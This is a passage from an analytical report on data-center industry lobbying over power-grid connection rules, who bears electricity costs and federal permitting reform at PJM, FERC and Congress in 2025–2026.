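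In August 2025, PJM Interconnection proposed a class of service for new loads of 50 megawatts or more that did not bring their own capacity. These customers would not have to pay for capacity in PJM's annual auction, but in an emergency PJM would cut their power before that of other large customers. The coalition criticized the plan, according to Energy Central's *PJM Interconnection's "Non-Capacity-Backed Load" (NCBL) Plan Panned, PJM Revises Sept. 15 (UPDATED)*. PJM later dropped the proposal.

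PJM's independent market monitor, which watches the market for abuse and poor design, went further and asked FERC to confirm that PJM could refuse or delay connections that threatened reliability. The coalition and a group of power producers asked FERC to dismiss the case, according to Particle's *PJM and Data Center Groups Ask FERC To Toss Market Monitor’s Large‑Load*. FERC did so in the spring of 2026, according to Public Citizen.

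PJM then developed a "connect and manage" plan, under which it could curtail large loads that lacked matching new generation. On June 30, 2026, the coalition proposed its own plan, the *DCC Connect & Manage Alternative*. It agreed that new capacity should accompany large new loads and that existing customers needed protection. But it wanted the states to lead, with each deciding whether to adopt interruptible service for large customers.

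This could give a data center a firm supply in one state and an interruptible one across the border. It also appears to conflict with the coalition's complaint, seven months earlier, about a patchwork of connection rules. The two positions are compatible if connection procedures are federal and retail service is a state matter. Both also suit the industry, because standard procedures help data centers connect faster and leaving interruptions to the states prevents PJM from imposing them everywhere at once.

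In October 2026, FERC rejected most of PJM's plan, saying that the curtailment terms intruded on the states' authority and appeared discriminatory (Howland, 2026, *FERC rejects most of PJM’s large load interconnection plan*). Both grounds resemble arguments the coalition had made. But state regulators had pressed the first for a year and had much more at stake in it, so the ruling is weak evidence that the coalition changed FERC's position.

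The grid operators answered the June orders with new tariff proposals in mid-November. On November 19, Patel (2026) counted responses from five operators in *Five Grid Operators Respond to FERC With Distinct Plans for Large-Load Integration*. Gayed (2026) later counted all six in the investment newsletter article *Six Grid Operators Answered FERC on Data Centers. Now Comes the Bill*.

PJM proposed to study new large loads and new power plants together in a one-year review, according to Howland (2026), *Grid operators file closely watched large load interconnection reforms at FERC*. This resembles the joint study that Microsoft had favored. A joint review could save money where a new plant and a new data center are close enough to reduce the need for new lines. Other operators focused on flexible loads, customers that bring their own capacity, and making costs clearer. FERC normally has 60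 days to act on a tariff filing, so its first decisions could come in January 2027.

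## Congress: permitting reform and who pays for power

Some of the Data Center Coalition's requests, such as limits on lawsuits over permits, need an act of Congress. Congress can also decide who pays for the power lines and plants that data centers need. The coalition wanted help with permits and lawsuits but was much less keen on a law assigning those costs, at least one that applied only to data centers.

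### Levi's requests

Levi testified before a House Oversight subcommittee on April 1, 2025. The *Written Testimony of Josh Levi* calls timely access to reliable energy the industry's greatest challenge and cites a McKinsey forecast that US data-center demand would grow from 25 gigawatts in 2024 to 80 gigawatts by 2030. It lists four groups of requests.

| Problem | What Levi asked for |
|---|---|
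| Power | More NEPA reform, shorter court cases over permits, and faster permitting of interstate transmission lines and nuclear plants |
| Equipment | More domestic manufacturing, a strategic reserve of transformers, and simpler, standardized designs |
| Workers | National technology hubs, training for veterans, and programs at community colleges and historically Black colleges |
| Utilities' financial risk | "Mechanisms or programs" that give utilities certainty when they build for large customers |

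Every data center needs transformers, which change the voltage of electricity. Some data-center equipment took more than two years to arrive, so a national reserve of transformers could help a project whose order was late. But if the government stocked the reserve during a shortage, it would at first compete for transformers with the developers it meant to help.

The request on financial risk is the vaguest of the four, and it could be the most expensive. Utilities worry about building a power plant for a data center that never opens, so some demand large financial guarantees from new customers. Levi complained that these guarantees tie up capital that companies could spend on more data centers, but he did not name a solution. A federal loan guarantee, for example, would protect the utility and free up the data center's money, but taxpayers would carry the risk. That would be hard to reconcile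 with the coalition's promise that its members pay their own way.

Other speakers at the hearing agreed with Levi on permits (transcript in House Committee on Oversight and Government Reform, *America's AI Moonshot*, 2025). Neil Chilson of the Abundance Institute, a nonprofit that promotes new technology, said two out of three federal environmental impact statements miss the two-year legal deadline. He asked Congress to streamline permitting and restrict "counterproductive litigation".

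Maxwell Frost, the subcommittee's senior Democrat, supported AI development but warned that data centers could raise utility bills. He also questioned what communities got in return, citing a Microsoft data center in Ohio that received a 15-year property tax exemption and was expected to create 30 jobs. Levi credited the industry with 4.7 million US jobs in 2023, using a study by the accounting firm PwC. The numbers are compatible because Frost was counting permanent jobs at one site, while PwC counted about 600,000 people who worked directly in the industry and attributed the rest of its total to the industry's effects elsewhere in the economy.

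The coalition also lobbied on taxes that year. After the House voted to cut back clean-energy subsidies in the One Big Beautiful Bill Act, the coalition asked Senate Majority Leader John Thune for "thoughtful and targeted changes" to preserve some of them, according to Construction Reporter's *Data Center Biggies Trying to Protect Tax Credits for Energy Projects*. The industry was short of electricity and had little reason to give up wind and solar power, so the coalition disagreed on this point with the White House, which favored coal and natural gas.

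### Do data centers already pay their full cost?

Levi told the subcommittee that coalition members were "committed to paying their full cost of service". He said data centers in Virginia, the world's largest market, already did so, and cited a December 2024 report by the state legislature's auditors, the Joint Legislative Audit and Review Commission.

The auditors' finding is better evidence than the industry's own claims, but it covers only current rates in one state. Rates divide a utility's existing costs among its customers. A data center could pay its full share of those costs today and still force the utility to build an expensive plant in five years, which other customers might help pay for.

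On October 28, 2025, twenty House Democrats wrote to Levi that households and small businesses were increasingly paying energy costs associated with data centers (Office of Rep. Kevin Mullin, *Letter on Data Centers and Rising Energy Bills DCC*, 2025). According to Broadband Breakfast, they asked whether Congress should consider minimum usage commitments, separate rate classes or upfront cost recovery.

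The coalition's views on the first two were already public. In its May 2025 letter to the Department of Energy, it accepted minimum-demand charges and opposed terms that covered only data centers. It is unclear whether the coalition ever answered the Democrats. Thirteen months later, Broadband Breakfast still listed the question about separate rate classes among those it wanted Levi to address.

The coalition made its main public case in May 2026. *Data center industry confronts the affordability debate* (Colman, 2026) reports that Levi said developers were going on offense against the idea that they were mainly to blame for rising bills. That month, the coalition released a review of more than 10 studies, written by the energy consulting firm E3. According to Broadband Breakfast, E3 found no evidence in past data that data centers had raised household bills under current rates. But the firm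 attributed roughly half of the recent rise in PJM's capacity prices to data centers.

The coalition had an interest in the first finding. The second is more persuasive coming from this source because it hurts the coalition's case.

Both can be true, partly because higher capacity prices take time to reach household bills, so a study of past bills can miss a recent increase. When a utility has spare plants and wires, a large new customer can also lower other people's bills by sharing the fixed costs. That benefit shrinks as the spare capacity runs out.

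PJM's capacity auction sets a price that applies to both existing and new customers, so extra demand can make everyone's capacity more expensive. In a made-up example, existing customers need 100,000 megawatts and pay $100 a day for each, or $10 million a day. Data centers then add 5,000 megawatts, and the price rises to $150. The data centers pay $750,000 a day, the full market price of their capacity, but existing customers now pay $15 million a day for the same amount of capacity as before.

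If data centers caused half of the price increase, as E3 found for PJM, they would be responsible for $2.5 million of the extra $5 million a day that existing customers pay. That is more than three times what the data centers pay for capacity. A company can therefore pay its full cost of service and still raise other customers' bills. Charging it for grid upgrades would not prevent this, because the price rose from a shortage of power plants, not wires.

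### The White House pledge

Companies that sign the White House's Ratepayer Protection Pledge of March 2026 promise to "build, bring, or buy" their own new power and to pay for grid upgrades. In the example above, 5,000 megawatts of new plants would match the new demand and should keep the price much closer to $100.

Seven technology companies were the first to sign the pledge, and the White House's list had grown to 327 organizations by late November, according to Broadband Breakfast. The coalition welcomed the pledge, which is voluntary. The number of signatures does not show how much new capacity anyone has built. A company could also contract with a plant that would have opened anyway, which would add nothing to the supply.

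### The Ratepayer Protection Act

The Ratepayer Protection Act, H.R. 9340, would have put part of this promise into federal law. In June 2026, its sponsors planned to make "large electricity users" pay upfront for infrastructure upgrades, as Portuondo and Siegel (2026) reported in *Energy and Commerce lawmakers to introduce data center bill*. The House Energy and Commerce Committee then narrowed the bill to sites of 100 megawatts or more that mainly power computing and data storage.

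The committee approved the new version unanimously in July, but its late changes drew industry opposition (Davidson, 2026, *Data center lobby grumbles about reworked Ratepayer Protection Act*). Levi said the changes to the bill "narrow its scope to single out the data center industry".

The Center for Data Innovation, a technology think tank, takes the same view in *Ratepayer Protection Act Should Apply to All Large Electricity Users* (2026). It supports making users of 100 megawatts or more pay for the upgrades they need, whatever their industry. As in the dispute at FERC, covering all large users rather than only data centers would make little difference in PJM, where consumer advocates say nearly all new large loads are data centers.

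The bill required state utility commissions only to consider, within two years, a standard under which the customer pays "the full, incremental cost" of upgrades. A commission could reject the standard, and states with similar policies could qualify for an exemption, according to E&E News' *Lawmakers, companies tread carefully on data center energy bill*. The research firm ClearView Energy Partners expected the bill to "largely reinforce" a change that states were already making, as Howland (2026) reported in *House passes ratepayer protection bill to limit data center cost shifts*.

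The coalition may have cared more about the precedent than the standard itself. If Congress defined data centers as a separate class of customer, state commissions could more easily do the same, and the coalition has opposed separate treatment in state cases.

The House passed the bill 417 to 3 on September 16, 2026. Levi's objection had been public for nearly two months, so the vote is strong evidence that the coalition could not stop a popular bill on electricity costs, or even get it broadened again.

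The bill then stalled in the Senate. CBS News' *Senate Democrat blocks House-passed bill to shield Americans* (2026) reports that a Democrat blocked it because it did not go far enough, and proposed an alternative. The stall therefore can't be credited to the industry.

Representative Greg Landsman, an Ohio Democrat who signed the letter to Levi, went further by proposing the No Harm Data Centers Act, which would give FERC "the sole authority" over retail rates for data centers above 50 megawatts. State commissions had strongly opposed a much smaller expansion of FERC's role. Under the bill, the coalition would face a single federal regulator setting rates specifically for its industry.

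### From the SPEED Act to the 2026 permitting bill

The coalition found it easier to support a permitting bill, the SPEED Act (H.R. 4776). Bruce Westerman, the Republican chair of the House Natural Resources Committee, and Jared Golden, a Democrat from Maine, introduced it. The bill would limit duplicate federal reviews and environmental lawsuits, and data centers were a key topic at its September 2025 hearing, according to Mondaq's *data centers a driving force behind bipartisan permitting reform*.

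These goals closely match what Levi had requested in April. The coalition had endorsed the bill by December 1, 2025, when it appeared on the House Natural Resources Committee's list of supporters, *SPEED Act Supporters 12.1.2025* (2025). The April 2026 version, *375+ Organizations in Support of H.R. 4776* (2026), includes Google, Meta, Microsoft, OpenAI, Anthropic, the American Petroleum Institute and the American Sheep Industry Association, but not Amazon. With so many supporters, it is very hard to say how much the coalition's endorsement mattered.

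Congress eventually passed a different bill, the Bipartisan American Affordability and Jobs Act, a permitting bill that two Democratic and two Republican senators introduced in September 2026. The Senate passed it 62–33 on November 19. The House passed it 249–176 on December 1 (KBFT, *Roll Call*, 2026). Trump signed it two days later (White House, *Congressional Bill H.R. 2347 Signed into Law*, 2026).

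The new law gives the industry much of what it wanted on permits. It changes four environmental statutes, including the National Historic Preservation Act, and expands federal authority over interstate transmission, according to EconoTimes' *Trump Signs Bipartisan American Affordability and Jobs Act Into Law* (2026). It also cuts the time opponents have to sue over an energy project from years to 150 days, according to Inquisitr's *Trump permitting law cuts window to sue over energy projects* (2026), a change the 2025 executive orders could not have made.

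A shorter deadline for filing suit reduces the risk that a lawsuit will stop a transmission line or pipeline long after its approval. It does not make courts decide cases faster, and it does not help a data center whose main obstacle is a county zoning board.

The law also contains the kind of rule the coalition had opposed. According to *What BAAJA bill means for data centers* (Edwards, 2026), the law directs federal regulators to require large data centers to pay for their electricity and the grid upgrades they need. States can use the revenue to lower other customers' rates, and utilities must report sales to data centers separately. The rule applies specifically to data centers, whereas FERC's June orders had covered all large loads. It is also stronger than H.R. 9340, which only called for states to consider a standard.

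Edwards reports an estimate from the office of Senator Martin Heinrich, who co-wrote the bill, that data centers could contribute about $55 billion toward transmission over the next decade, roughly $35 billion more than under current policy. The estimate, which relies on a report by the consulting firm Grid Strategies, is difficult to reconcile with the coalition's claim. If $55 billion is the industry's fair share, it is now on course to pay only about $20 billion of that, but if members already pay their full cost, the new rule would overcharge them.

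The answer depends partly on what counts as a data center's cost, since the coalition wants everyone who benefits from a new power line to share its cost. Heinrich's office also had a reason to publicize a large number because it was trying to win votes for the bill.

### The fight over the bill

Data centers were unpopular by then. Heatmap polling cited in its article *What the Permitting Bill Says About Data Centers* (2026) found that 71 percent of Americans would oppose a data center near their home, up from 42 percent a year earlier. Supporters of the bill therefore emphasized its cost rule. The climate group Evergreen Action titled its defense of the bill *BAAJA Is a Clean Energy Affordability Bill, Not a Pro Data Center Bill* (2026).

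On October 13, 185 community, labor, climate and environmental justice groups asked congressional leaders to reject the legislation as a "back-door deal" for AI data centers and the fossil-fuel projects that would power them. The Center for Biological Diversity adds in *185 Groups Slam Permitting Bill’s Sweetheart Deal for Data Centers* (2026) that weaker environmental safeguards would mean more gas-powered data centers, dirtier air and less water for nearby communities.

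A cost rule does not answer this objection, because if the law makes it easier to build pipelines and power plants, the industry could pay every dollar it owes and still cause more pollution. Two academics, Cha and Kircher (2026), also doubted that the rule would save households much. Their memo to congressional staff, *BAAJA Data Center Provisions Have Few Affordability Benefits*, predicted a faster buildout with "little or no affordability benefit".

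But the groups' description of the bill as a deal for data centers was too narrow, because the bill also covers transmission lines, pipelines and public transit. Citing a leaked transcript, Heatmap reports that within hours of the bill's release, opponents were planning to link it to data centers. Heatmap also rejects some supporters' claim that the bill would not help data centers at all.

The vote divided Democrats. DiGangi (2026), in *Permitting reform bill heads to House as Democratic divisions persist*, reports that some would not accept the changes to environmental law and to state and tribal authority, while others thought they could get no better deal under a Republican president. Forty-six House Democrats voted for the bill, according to Common Dreams' *'Death Sentence for Our Planet'* (2026).

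The coalition appears to have taken no public position on the bill, although it had openly endorsed the SPEED Act. Silence would have made sense, because the bill combined limits on lawsuits that the coalition had sought for more than a year with a cost rule that applied only to data centers.

### A late exemption

The cost rule may soon cover fewer data centers. On December 3, the day Trump signed the law, the Senate passed a follow-up bill, S. 5848, by unanimous consent. According to *Congress Is Fast-Tracking A New BAAJA Data-Center Loophole* (Johnson, 2026), a post on a climate blog that opposes the change, the bill would exempt data centers that mainly provide internet or cable access, telecommunications or other communications services.

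The environmental law group Earthjustice, which Johnson quotes, called the exemption's effect uncertain and warned that it might cover all cloud services, including Microsoft Azure and Google Cloud, and AI services such as ChatGPT. That broad reading would exempt much of what the coalition's largest members do and leave little of the $55 billion to collect. Under a narrow reading, the exemption would cover buildings that house telephone and broadband equipment, which few complaints about AI's effect on electricity bills were about. FERC and the courts would probably have to decide which reading applies.

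Johnson does not report that the coalition asked for the exemption. The coalition's stated complaint was that Congress had singled out data centers, and exempting some of them would not extend the rule to steel mills or other large users. The exemption could still save the coalition's members a lot of money.

House leaders plan to bring up S. 5848, probably on December 8, under a fast procedure that requires a two-thirds majority. The permitting bill itself received 249 of 425 votes, 35 short of the 284 it would have needed under that procedure.
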